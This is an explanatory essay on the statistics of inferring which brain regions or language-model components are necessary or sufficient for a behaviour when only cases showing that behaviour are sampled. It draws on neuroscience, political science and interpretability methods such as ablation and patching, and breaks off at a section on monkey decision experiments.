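# Inferring what causes a behaviour from cases selected because the behaviour occurred, in neuroscience and AI interpretability

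## What does it mean to call a component necessary or sufficient for a behaviour?

Neuroscientists try to find out which parts of a brain produce a given behaviour. Researchers in AI interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, do the same for the parts of a model. Both groups call a part "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour, often after examining only cases in which the behaviour occurred.

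In a well-known example from research on voluntary movement, Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked people in 1964 to flex a finger abruptly at moments of their own choosing, 15 to 25 seconds apart. They recorded the brain's electrical activity with electrodes on the scalp, aligned the recordings to the instant the finger began to move, and averaged them. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes a slow rise in negative voltage in this average, starting about 1.5 seconds before the movement. Neuroscientists named this rise the readiness potential and traditionally interpreted it as the brain preparing for the movement.

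The rise replicates very well. But Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* that researchers sample only stretches of recording that end in a movement, and that in tasks of this kind they never observe what happens when no movement comes. The same rise could happen several times a minute, mostly with no movement following, and these recordings would not show it.

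### Cases, components and four cells

A *component* is the part that researchers say causes the behaviour. In a brain, it may be a region, a neuron or a signal such as the readiness potential. A language model is a neural network that computes a continuation of an input text, called the prompt. In a language model, the component may be an artificial neuron or a larger part of the network.

A *positive case* is a trial, patient or prompt in which the behaviour occurred. A *negative case* is one in which the behaviour could have occurred but did not. Someone who sits ready to flex a finger and keeps it still for ten seconds provides a negative case, but the same person asleep provides none, or at best a useless one. The most informative negative case is a *matched control*, which is as similar as possible to a positive case except that the behaviour did not occur. Researchers *select on the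 behaviour* when they choose cases because the behaviour occurred in them.

Every case falls into one of four cells. Here they are for the finger movements:

| | Behaviour occurred (positive cases) | Behaviour did not occur (negative cases) |
|---|---|---|
| **Component active** | *a*: signal rises, finger moves | *b*: signal rises, finger stays still |
| **Component inactive** | *c*: no rise, finger moves | *d*: no rise, finger stays still |

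A sample of positive cases fills cells *a* and *c* and leaves *b* and *d* blank. Blank means unknown, which is easy to mistake for zero. (For studies of brain damage the labels need translating: the upper row holds people with damage to the region, and the "behaviour" is the deficit, such as a loss of speech.)

A researcher with only half the table can still work out how often the component is active when the behaviour occurs, which is *a*/(*a* + *c*), or P(component | behaviour). But cell *b* is needed to work out how often the behaviour follows when the component is active, which is *a*/(*a* + *b*), or P(behaviour | component). These two proportions can differ greatly. For example, every lottery winner bought a ticket, but hardly anyone who buys a ticket wins. To convert one proportion into the other, a researcher needs *base rates*, which are how often the behaviour and the component's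 activity each occur in the whole population of cases.

People often confuse how likely a component is to be active when a behaviour occurs with how likely the behaviour is to occur when the component is active. Bernard (2020) gives a classic example from brain imaging. If I experience fear, region Z is active; therefore, if region Z is active, I am experiencing fear. The inference swaps the two halves of an "if" sentence, which can easily make a true sentence false. Region Z might also be active in surprise, pain or any state of high arousal.

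### The strict sense

In logic, C is necessary for B when B never occurs without C, and sufficient for B when B occurs whenever C does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of a locked front door. If I opened the door without violence, I used the key, so using the key is necessary for opening it that way. In the table, strict necessity means that cell *c* is empty, and strict sufficiency means that cell *b* is empty. The cell must be empty across everything that could happen, not only in the cases somebody collected.

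A sample of positive cases can therefore still test strict necessity, since a single finger movement without the rise would refute it. The sample has no bearing on strict sufficiency, because none of its cases can fall in *b*.

Both conditions are far stronger than the observation that C and B occur together, which requires only at least one case in cell *a*. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* classes the great majority of findings about brain and mind as correlates of this weaker kind. For example, the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, is active when we feel fear, and the hippocampus is more active when we memorise. The paper places necessary conditions one level above correlates. Its example is synchronous activity in the loops between the thalamus and the cortex, which it considers necessary for any conscious experience.

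Logical necessity and sufficiency don't imply causation, which is what researchers want to establish. Grace Lindsay gives the example of bachelors in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, and being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, but neither causes the other. Also, whenever C is sufficient for B, B is necessary for C. So if stimulating some brain region always made a mouse cry, the cry would count as a necessary condition of the stimulation, even though the stimulation caused the cry.

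In causal claims, both terms must be defined by what would happen if the component were changed. A component is *necessary* if the behaviour would not have occurred without it, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when the component is active, given stated background conditions. Observation alone may not establish either, even with cases of all four combinations (component active or inactive, behaviour present or absent), because a third factor could be driving both the component and the behaviour.

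### How neuroscientists test for it

Neuroscientists have roughly four sources of evidence. They can record activity during the behaviour, but *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* notes that this yields only correlations, however precise the instruments. They can study lesions, meaning damage from disease, injury or surgery. They can temporarily inactivate a region, for instance with a drug, or with light in animals whose neurons they have made light-sensitive. They can also stimulate a region.

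Experimenters test necessity by inactivating a component and sufficiency by stimulating it. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review centred on the auditory cortex, describes a stimulation experiment in which monkeys sorted sounds into categories while experimenters passed small currents into the cortex. Stimulating one auditory area biased their choices towards the category that matched the sound frequency to which cells at that site responded most strongly; stimulating another auditory area did not. This bias falls well short of the behaviour always occurring when the component is active, but experimenters still report such results as evidence of sufficiency.

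This difference between how experimenters and logicians use the words has caused a long-running dispute. Lindsay discusses the published claim that a brainstem structure is necessary and sufficient for the cries of mice. The structure may be necessary, but it is not sufficient in the logician's sense, because a mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords to cry. Lindsay partly concedes that this objection is pedantic, but the same problem arises within the brain. Other circuits lie between the stimulated region and the muscles. How they work depends on chemicals called neuromodulators, and the experimenter usually doesn't know what state those circuits were in. A second laboratory with a slightly different set-up may find them in a different state and reach the opposite conclusion. The behaviour results from a large set of jointly sufficient conditions, and researchers almost never know the full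 set.

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that the phrase misapplies formal logic and causes confusion, especially in neuroscience. They prefer "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists have long used the phrase as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment and never meant it as formal logic. This seems right about how biologists talk, but readers take the shorthand to mean more than the experiment showed. If silencing a region stopped the cries in one set-up, calling the region "necessary for crying" invites conclusions about mice, moods and kinds of cry that nobody tested. Since biologists will keep using the phrase, the practical remedy is to state the background conditions each time, which is why the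 definition of sufficiency above includes them.

Claims about necessity also need to state their conditions. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* observes that a researcher who planned experiments from that literature alone might never have discovered that activating the dentate gyrus can be sufficient for retrieval. If animals can perform a behaviour without a region, the region is unnecessary under the conditions of that experiment, but it may still play a role under others.

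### How interpretability researchers test for it

Language models are easier to experiment on than brains. A researcher can read every number the network computes, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt with nothing else altered.

Most current models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a block of artificial neurons that transforms the information at each position. The numbers that a part of the network computes on a given prompt are its *activations*. Researchers also treat patterns in these numbers as components. A *feature* is a pattern that corresponds to some human concept, and it is often a *direction*, a fixed combination of many neurons' activity.

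Reading a model's activations is the counterpart of recording from a brain, and has the same limits. Researchers usually test necessity by *ablation*, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. In *patching*, they copy a component's activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. If an activation copied from a run that shows the behaviour produces it in a run that otherwise lacks it, they count that as evidence of sufficiency. A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, and its *faithfulness* is how closely it reproduces the full model's output when the rest of the model is disabled.

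*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a small circuit that illustrates Lindsay's point about jointly sufficient conditions in a system simple enough to check. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to continue with C, because C followed B the last time. In a small two-layer model, two kinds of attention head produce this behaviour together. One writes information about each item onto the position after it, so the position of C contains information about B. The other, the induction head, finds that information and retrieves C. In that model the two kinds of head are sufficient together, but the induction head is not sufficient on its own.

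In larger models the clean yes or no mostly disappears, and researchers use a graded sense of the words instead. Barez and colleagues give strict definitions (remove the component and the behaviour disappears; leave only the component active and the behaviour occurs) but also propose scores. Take any measure of how well the model performs the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts that exercise it:

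- necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated ÷ score of the intact model)
- sufficiency = score with everything except the component replaced ÷ score of the intact model

Suppose the intact model scores 0.80, the model without the component scores 0.20, and the component working alone scores 0.48. The component's necessity is then 0.75 and its sufficiency 0.60. Because necessity is an average here, 0.75 could mean that every prompt loses three quarters of its score, or that three prompts in four lose everything and the fourth is untouched. In the second case, the model has another way of producing the behaviour, so the component is not strictly necessary. The sufficiency score is also a harsher test than stimulation in a brain, because the component has to work alone, whereas stimulation leaves the rest of the brain working normally. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely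 small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and attribute this largely to distributed computation and redundant pathways.

### Necessary for this behaviour, or for everything

A component can pass a test of necessity and still be of no interest. Barack, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience*, imagine an animal that has learnt to fear a sound. Many neuroscientists would say that the amygdala causes the fearful behaviour and the ear does not. Yet disrupting either one at random would affect the behaviour. The ear is a cause in the sense that the behaviour depends on it, but it is no more involved in fear than in anything else an animal does in response to sound.

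The ear lacks *specificity*, the degree to which a component matters for this behaviour and not for others. For models, Barez and colleagues score specificity as the component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If ablation lowers performance by 0.60 on the target and by 0.30 on each of two controls, specificity is 0.60 ÷ 1.20, or 0.5. Adding more controls can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so it means little unless the reader knows which controls were used.

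A condition shows *trivial necessity* when it is present in every positive case only because it is present in nearly all cases. The heart was beating before every finger movement that Kornhuber and Deecke recorded, and presumably the laboratory had electricity. Stopping the heart would have prevented the movements, whereas cutting the power would have spoiled the recordings without preventing the movements. Both conditions were present in every positive case, as was the readiness potential, so we can't distinguish the three by looking only at those cases.

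### Why positive cases are the ones at hand

Researchers know this table, but they neglect negative cases because they encounter the positive ones first. Paul Broca linked a region of the left frontal cortex to speech through an autopsy on a patient who had lost the ability to speak. He examined the brain because of the speech defect. People with similar damage and no complaint have little reason to see a neurologist.

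For movements, the obstacle to studying cases where the behaviour did not occur is technical. Schurger and colleagues explain that the readiness potential is about ten times weaker than the surrounding noise, so researchers have had to average more than thirty trials to see it. Averaging requires a moment in each trial at which to line the trials up. The onset of a movement provides that moment, but when no movement occurs, researchers have to invent a rule for where the comparison stretch begins and ends.

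In language model research, the selection happens when researchers define the task. According to Barez and colleagues, much work on circuits defines a capability as a set of prompts that exercise it, and counts a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that set. A researcher studying how a model refuses harmful requests, for example, will naturally write harmful requests. The researcher then has to deliberately build a second set, of prompts that the model might have refused but did not. It is not obvious whether that set should contain harmful requests the model failed to refuse, harmless requests that sound alarming, or ordinary questions about cooking.

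## What do cases in which the behaviour occurred show on their own?

Suppose a researcher collects 100 positive cases and finds the component active in 95 of them. This may be excellent evidence that the component has something to do with the behaviour, or no evidence at all, and the researcher cannot tell which from these cases alone. Most readers would still take it as good evidence.

### The same positives in two populations

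Write B for the behaviour and C for the component being active. The probability that both occur in a case equals P(C | B) × P(B), and it also equals P(B | C) × P(C). Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(C) gives Bayes' rule:

P(B | C) = P(C | B) × P(B) ÷ P(C)

The positive cases supply P(C | B), which is 95%. They supply neither of the base rates, P(B) and P(C). And P(C) depends on the negatives, because it adds up the component's activity in both kinds of case:

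P(C) = P(C | B) × P(B) + P(C | not B) × P(not B)

If the 100 positives are the only ones in a population of 1,000 cases, the behaviour's base rate is 10%. The component could be active in many or few of the 900 negatives.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with the component active | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Negatives with the component active | 855 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
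| P(B \| C) | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% | 95 ÷ 140 = 68% |
| P(B \| not C) | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 5 ÷ 860 = 0.6% |

In population 1, the behaviour is equally likely whether or not the component is active. In population 2, it is more than a hundred times as likely when the component is active. Yet the positives are identical in both populations, so no analysis of them could reveal which population they came from. Collecting more positives would only make the 95% estimate more precise.

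Knowing how common the behaviour is is not enough to determine P(B | C). With a base rate of 10%, P(B | C) could be anywhere from 9.5%, if the component is active in all of the negatives, to 100%, if it is active in none of them. The researcher also needs to know how often the component is active overall. A later section on corrections explains what can be done with both rates.

If the component's rates of activity in positives and negatives stay the same, P(B | C) is lower when the behaviour is rarer. In population 2, the component is active in 95% of positives and 5% of negatives. If the behaviour occurred in only one case in 1,000 at those rates, the component would be active in 950 positives and 49,950 negatives out of a million cases, so P(B | C) would be about 2%.

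Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* discusses John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century example of wind and rain in England, where westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones. Even if wind and rain were unconnected, a diary of wet days alone would show a westerly wind about two times out of three. That proportion therefore gives us no reason to think that they are connected.

### What a positive case can refute

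Positive cases are better at ruling out claims. Five of the 100 lacked the component, which shows, without any negative cases, that it is not strictly necessary in either population, provided it really was inactive in those five. Sekhon points out that random measurement error makes even a strict relation look probabilistic. Noise swamps the readiness potential in any single trial, so one finger movement without a visible rise is weak evidence that the potential was absent.

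An apparent exception can also prompt researchers to examine a case more closely. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of an article from 1998, gives the example of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who asked why arguments against slavery became more popular in the United States between 1843 and 1857, which economic historians regard as prosperous years. This is puzzling only to someone who thinks that economic arguments need hard times to succeed. Fogel argued that the general prosperity hid a depression among workers in the north. If he was right, this was a real discovery, and the case was not an exception. But anyone who wants to defend a favourite condition can do the same, since a determined search will usually find some hardship somewhere.

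If the component was active in all 100 positive cases, the researcher could say that exceptions are rare, but not that there are none. If the component were inactive in 3% of positive cases in the population, a random sample of 100 would include none of those exceptions about one time in twenty.

Cases in which the behaviour occurred cannot test whether a factor is sufficient for it, however many are collected, because any counterexample would be a case in which the factor was present and the behaviour did not occur.

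### Conditions that are nearly always there

A researcher has to compare the positives with the negatives to detect trivial necessity, such as that of a heartbeat before every finger movement. Dion observes that graduation ceremonies precede every presidential election and that oxygen is present for each one. Both are also present in years without elections. In population 1, the component is active in 95% of positives and 95% of negatives, so its high score among the positives reflects only how common it is.

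Dion warns against reading too much into this comparison. A researcher who rejects every condition that is equally common in positives and negatives will rightly reject graduation ceremonies, but will also reject oxygen, without which there would be no elections. They will also accept election-night television, which is common on election nights and rare otherwise, although the broadcasts don't make elections possible. So negatives can show that a condition is trivial, but they can't show whether the behaviour would have occurred without it. Finding that out requires removing the condition.

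Triviality still matters, because people who ask what causes a behaviour usually want to know why it occurred in some cases and not in others. A condition present in every case, whether or not the behaviour occurred, can't explain that difference, even if the behaviour requires it.

Standard necessity scores can fail to reveal this. Coincidence Analysis, a method that public health researchers use to find combinations of causes, scores necessity by P(C | B) and sufficiency by P(B | C). Analysts typically accept a relation when its score passes a threshold between 0.7 and 1. The component in population 1 has a necessity score of 0.95 and would pass most thresholds in that range, although its activity has no connection with the behaviour. De Souter and Baumgartner argue in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis* that both scores become unreliable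 when the cause or the outcome is very common or very rare. They add that neither score uses the cases in which cause and outcome are both absent, of which there are 45 in population 1 and 855 in population 2.

### Two causes that seem to exclude each other

Selecting on the behaviour also distorts how components appear to be related. Suppose two components are each active in 10% of cases, independently of each other. Either one produces the behaviour, and nothing else does. Out of 1,000 cases, both are active in 10, only the first in 90, only the second in 90, and neither in 810. The behaviour therefore occurs in 190 cases.

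Each component is active in 100 of these 190 positives, or 53%. But among the 100 positives with the first component active, the second is active in only 10. Among the 90 without the first, the second is active in all 90, because the behaviour occurs only when at least one of them is active. A researcher who looks only at positives might well conclude that one component suppresses the other, even though the two are independent in the whole population.

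Statisticians call this *collider bias*, because the causal arrows from the two components collide at the behaviour. It is also called Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it among hospital patients in 1946. The direction of the distortion depends on how the causes combine. If the behaviour requires both components, it occurs in only 10 of the 1,000 cases, and both are active in all 10, so they look as if they always fire together even though they are independent.

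The first version of the example also shows that how often a component appears in positive cases is a poor guide to whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. Both components are sufficient, yet each is missing from almost half of the positive cases. A researcher who ranked components by this frequency would put both below the irrelevant component of population 1.

### The dispute in political science

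Political scientists call choosing cases because the outcome occurred "selecting on the dependent variable". They have argued about it for decades, partly because they study rare events such as revolutions. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) objected that a researcher who examines only the countries with the outcome learns what those countries have in common, which is "only half the information needed".

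One of Geddes's examples concerns economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control of labour, and many scholars who studied them concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The five countries were all fairly high on both, but among them more repression did not go with more growth. Among East Asian countries it did, and differences in repression statistically accounted for 56% of the differences in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7%, and more repression went with slightly less growth.

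The East Asian result is the most instructive, because a specialist in the region could have produced it without choosing any country for its growth. East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region still meant selecting on the outcome, through something that correlates with it. Geddes adds that comparing just two variables can't prove that repression is irrelevant to growth.

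Her other main target was the sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which examined the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol included some contrasting cases, but Geddes found none for the claim that foreign military threats contribute to revolutions. She tested that claim on Latin American countries that she judged to meet Skocpol's other conditions. She used a demanding measure of threat, which required a country to have lost a war and also been invaded or lost territory, and she allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

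| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated within the previous 20 years | 1 (Bolivia) | 7 |
| Not defeated | 2 (Mexico, Nicaragua) | "all others" |

Geddes concluded that a broader choice of cases would have led Skocpol to a different view.

Dion's defence is that the right sample depends on the claim. If the claim is that threat is sufficient for revolution, the seven defeats without a revolution refute it, and Skocpol's sample of three revolutions could not have included them. If the claim is that threat is necessary, the seven defeats are irrelevant and only Mexico and Nicaragua count against it. Dion also finds the language of necessity in the growth literature, where one author calls a quiescent labour force a prerequisite of development. To test such a claim, a researcher should collect fast-growing countries and check whether each repressed labour.

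This logic is correct, but it's easy to lose track of which outcome defines the sample, as Dion himself does in discussing another book. Richard Lebow studied 13 international crises in which deterrence had failed. He listed four conditions as necessary for deterrence to succeed, found that eight of the crises met them, and took this as evidence against deterrence theory. Dion rightly replies that meeting a necessary condition never guarantees success. But he then treats the other five crises, which did not meet the conditions, as support for the theory. They don't support it, because a case in which deterrence succeeded without the conditions would count against the theory, and a sample of failures can't contain such a case.

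Dion also argues that a test of necessity needs few positive cases. He starts with even odds between two hypotheses: that the condition is present in every positive case, and that it is present in half of them. Finding the condition in a positive case is certain under the first hypothesis and has a probability of one half under the second, so each such case doubles the odds in favour of the first. The probability that the condition is necessary rises to 67% after one case, 94% after four and 97% after five.

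The result depends almost entirely on the one half assumed for the rival hypothesis. If the component had nothing to do with the behaviour, it would be active in positives as often as in negatives, so the natural figure to use is P(C | not B). At the 5% of population 2, a single positive case with the component active would take the probability past 95%. At the 95% of population 1, it would take 58 in a row. Dion accepts that the number of cases needed rises sharply when the condition would be common anyway. But a researcher who has only positives doesn't know P(C | not B), and so can't tell whether the required number is 1 or 58.

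This also weakens Dion's reply about Mexico and Nicaragua. Geddes had remarked that any measure of threat loose enough to include them would also add dozens of country-years (one country in one year) with a threat and no revolution. Dion answers that these extra cases don't matter to the claim that a threat is necessary for revolution. They don't refute that claim, but if Geddes is right, threats in this looser sense are common, and a common condition will often precede revolutions whether or not it has anything to do with them.

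In 2000 Bear Braumoeller and Gary Goertz also defended using positive cases to test necessary conditions. Seawright (2002) disagreed in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*, arguing that every case in a carefully defined population helps to test such claims. In their reply, *Watching Your Posterior*, Braumoeller and Goertz called Seawright's technique a fundamental critique of their procedure and of Dion's.

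The two positions differ less than they seem to. Negatives add nothing to the test of necessity once the rate in the rival hypothesis is fixed, as Dion fixes it at one half, but they provide the data for estimating that rate when it is unknown. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers nearly always have to estimate it, since they rarely know in advance how often a neuron or an attention head is active when the behaviour doesn't occur.

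Sekhon instead asks whether threat makes revolution more likely, which is closer to what most people want to know about a cause. That requires counts for all four cells of Geddes's table, and Geddes had left one uncounted. He fills it with 20-year spans in which a country had neither a defeat nor a revolution. Revolution then follows 1 in 8 defeats and occurs in 1 in 18 spans without a defeat, or 1 in 34 on a more generous count. Geddes's table therefore gives some support to Skocpol's claim, if the claim is read as one about probability.

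The evidence leans only slightly that way, since the 1 in 8 rests on Bolivia alone and Sekhon can't say whether the difference is statistically significant. He also warns that weak states may attract both invasions and revolutions, in which case removing the threat might have changed nothing. He still agrees with Geddes about the design, because Skocpol had not supplied the data the comparison requires.

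Geddes is right that positive cases alone can't show that a component is sufficient for a behaviour or makes it more likely. They can show that a component isn't necessary, as Dion argues, but his method can confirm that it is necessary only with a figure that these cases don't provide.

### Explaining a single case

Some researchers want to explain only a single case, such as how a language model produced one particular output or why one patient stopped speaking. They can fairly reply that base rates for other cases are irrelevant to their question. Geddes similarly calls studies of selected cases ideal for working out in detail how phenomena come about, although she denies that they can test the theories they suggest.

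In the two-component example, the explanation of a single case differs from the general claim. Of the 100 positives with the first component active, 90 have the second inactive. In each of those 90, the behaviour occurred because of the first component and would not have occurred without it. But the first component is not necessary for the behaviour in general, since the behaviour occurs without it in 90 other positives. In the remaining 10 cases, both components are active, and removing the first would not have prevented the behaviour. An explanation that is right for one case can therefore be wrong for another, even when the behaviour and the first component's activity look the same in both.

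Philosophers now associate Mackie (1965) with the view that a cause is an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect, though other sets could have produced it too. This definition fits single cases better than the view from which *Causes and Conditions* begins, that a cause is both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Each component in the example meets the weaker definition, although neither is necessary in general.

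The defence of single-case explanation therefore succeeds within its limits, but it doesn't make such an explanation easy to establish. The claim that the behaviour would not have occurred without the component is about what would have happened, so a recording of what did happen can't settle it. A researcher can test the claim in a language model by rerunning the same prompt with the component removed, but can't rerun a patient's stroke.

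Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should concern qualitative researchers even if they don't care whether their findings generalise. I think one reason is that every case has many conditions, and we rely on beliefs about other cases to pick out one of them as the cause. A fire investigator blames faulty wiring rather than oxygen because all houses contain oxygen and few burn. But an investigator who has only inspected burnt houses can't tell from those inspections alone whether faulty wiring is just as common in houses that haven't burned.

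## Does switching the component off or on solve the problem?

Experimenters can often come close to rerunning an event with one component switched off, by silencing a region in a mouse or by ablating an attention head and rerunning the prompt. If they choose at random when to switch the component off, no third factor can determine when it is off, so any reliable difference in behaviour must come from the switching. This removes *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something else affects both the component and the behaviour.

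Randomly assigning the intervention does not affect which cases enter the experiment. A researcher might collect 200 prompts that a language model refused, ablate a component, and find that the refusals stop. This experiment gives a causal result, but it includes only prompts that the model had refused.

### Two probabilities about two groups of cases

In 1999, the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed definitions that make precise the limits of experiments that switch a component off or on. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how to use data to estimate the quantities he had defined.

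- The *probability of necessity* (PN) concerns cases in which the component was active and the behaviour occurred. It is the share of them in which the behaviour would not have occurred had the component been inactive.
- The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) concerns cases in which the component was inactive and the behaviour did not occur. It is the share of them in which the behaviour would have occurred had the component been active.

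In the four-cell table, PN is about cell *a* and PS is about cell *d*, so no case counts towards both. Tian and Pearl illustrate the difference with exposure to something harmful. A court needs PN when it has to judge whether a person who was exposed and fell ill would have stayed healthy without the exposure. PS is relevant to a policy maker who worries about what the exposure would do to healthy, unexposed people.

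Ablating a component in positive cases therefore estimates PN. It can't estimate PS, because the sample contains no cases from cell *d*, and the component is already on in cell *a*. Even if ablation removed the behaviour in every case, PS could still be close to zero.

Ablation is still a large advance on recording. Recordings of positives alone couldn't distinguish the previous section's population 1, where the component was irrelevant, from population 2, where it mattered a lot. Under the two assumptions explained below, ablating the component in the 95 positives where it was active would never remove the behaviour in population 1, but would remove it in about 94 of them in population 2.

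### Where the formulas come from

Suppose each case is one of three kinds. In some, the behaviour occurs whether or not the component is active. In others, it never occurs. In the rest, which we can call responsive, it occurs only if the component is active.

This list leaves out cases in which the behaviour occurs only if the component is *inactive*. *Monotonicity* is the assumption that there are no such cases, so switching the component on never prevents the behaviour. The other assumption is *no confounding*, which means here that each of the three kinds makes up the same share of cases with the component active as of cases with it inactive. Randomly switching the component on and off ensures this, apart from chance differences.

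P(B | not C) is then the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs regardless, and P(B | C) is that share plus the responsive share. Subtracting one from the other gives the responsive share. To get PN, we divide it by the share of component-active cases with the behaviour. To get PS, we divide it by the share of component-inactive cases without the behaviour:

PN = [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)] ÷ P(B | C)

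PS = [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)] ÷ [1 − P(B | not C)]

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1,000 of 10,000 cases with the component active and in 10 of 10,000 cases without it. About 10 of the 1,000 would have occurred anyway, and the other 990 depended on the component, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0.99. Switching the component on would have produced the behaviour in 990 of the 9,990 cases that had neither, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is about 0.10.

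Ablating this component in positive cases would remove the behaviour 99 times out of 100, but activating it in ordinary cases would have no effect nine times out of ten. A researcher who tried only the ablation might well conclude that the component controls the behaviour.

PN also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, P(B | C) ÷ P(B | not C). Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible for a disease. That corresponds to a PN above one half, or "more probable than not".

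### When the assumptions fail

Experimenters who combine recordings with an intervention do not need to assume that there is no confounding. Suppose that in 1,000 trials a region is active 400 times and an animal presses a lever 200 times, 160 of them with the region active. P(B | C) is 0.40 and P(B | not C) is about 0.07, so the formula gives a PN of 0.83. The experimenter then silences the region in another 1,000 comparable trials, and the animal still presses 80 times. Silencing has removed 120 presses, which must all come from the 160 or so that would have occurred with the region active. PN is therefore 120 ÷ 160, or 0.75. The estimate from recordings alone was too high because something else, perhaps arousal, made both the activity and the presses more likely.

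This calculation still needs monotonicity, which is harder to secure because randomising doesn't help. For example, a component might trigger the behaviour in 10% of cases and suppress it in a different 10%, while the remaining 80% never show it. Every case that shows the behaviour with the component on depends on the component, so the true PN is 1. But the behaviour occurs in 10% of cases whether the component is on or off, so the formula gives a PN of 0. Without monotonicity, the data yield only a range for PN, which the section on study designs discusses.

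Sorting cases into kinds also assumes there is a fact about what each case would have done. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) considers mechanisms that are themselves random, so that the outcome is still a matter of chance even when every cause is fixed. If there are no unobserved causes, PN is then P(not B | not C) and PS is P(B | C). This changes little for the component in the worked example, where PN becomes 0.999 and PS stays at 0.10. But in population 1, where the component does not change how often the behaviour occurs, PN rises from 0 to 0.90.

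Switching off a component that has no effect on a behaviour can still seem to stop it, because the test draws the outcome again. A behaviour with a base rate of 10% will be absent nine times in ten. This can mislead researchers who study language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Some prompts are in a sample of positives only because the behaviour happened to occur on one run. If a researcher ablates a component and reruns those prompts, part of the behaviour will disappear by chance. The researcher can measure how much by rerunning the prompts with nothing ablated.

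### Redundant and permissive components

Ablation can also miss causes. In the previous section, X and Y were independent components, either of which could produce the behaviour alone, and nothing else could. Suppose each is active in 90% of cases instead of 10%. Out of 1,000 cases, both are active in 810, only X in 90, only Y in 90, and neither in 10.

If we ablate X in the 900 cases where it is active, the behaviour disappears only in the 90 where Y is inactive, so X's probability of necessity (PN) is 0.10. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1, because switching X on would produce the behaviour in all 10 cases that lack it. Ablating both components would abolish the behaviour in every case. A researcher who ablated components one at a time would rank X and Y near the bottom of the list, although together they are the whole cause. Testing pairs would find them, but 1,000 components make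 499,500 pairs.

The brain's control of eye movements is a real example. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on techniques for disrupting brain activity, electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes an animal's eyes jump. Destroying one of these areas impairs the movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment.

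Components that merely permit a behaviour cause the opposite problem. Anderson and Sternberg compare them to petrol. A car won't move without petrol, but a fuller tank doesn't make it go faster, whereas pressing harder on the accelerator does. They call the petrol *permissive* and the accelerator *instructive*. Removing either stops the car, so a test of necessity can't distinguish them. An experimenter has to increase the component's activity and see whether the behaviour increases too.

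If the behaviour never occurs without a permissive component, the component's probability of necessity (PN) is 1 and its probability of sufficiency (PS) equals P(B | C). Fuel, for example, is permissive for driving, so filling the empty tanks of parked cars would move only those whose drivers were already trying to leave.

| | P(B \| C) | P(B \| not C) | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
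| X, when X and Y are each active in 10% of cases | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| X, when X and Y are each active in 90% of cases | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A permissive component | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

X works the same way in both of its rows. Its PN falls from 0.90 to 0.10 only because Y is active more often, so PN depends on a component's surroundings as well as on the component itself. The permissive component has nearly the same probabilities as the one in the worked example, which might be a true trigger that needs some rare further condition. We can't tell from these probabilities alone whether a component is permissive or a trigger of that kind.

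### An area that tracks decisions

Experiments on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey cortex, show how hard it can be to interpret a failure to find an effect. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained two rhesus macaques to watch a patch of motion for about a second and report its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), whose neurons respond to visual motion.

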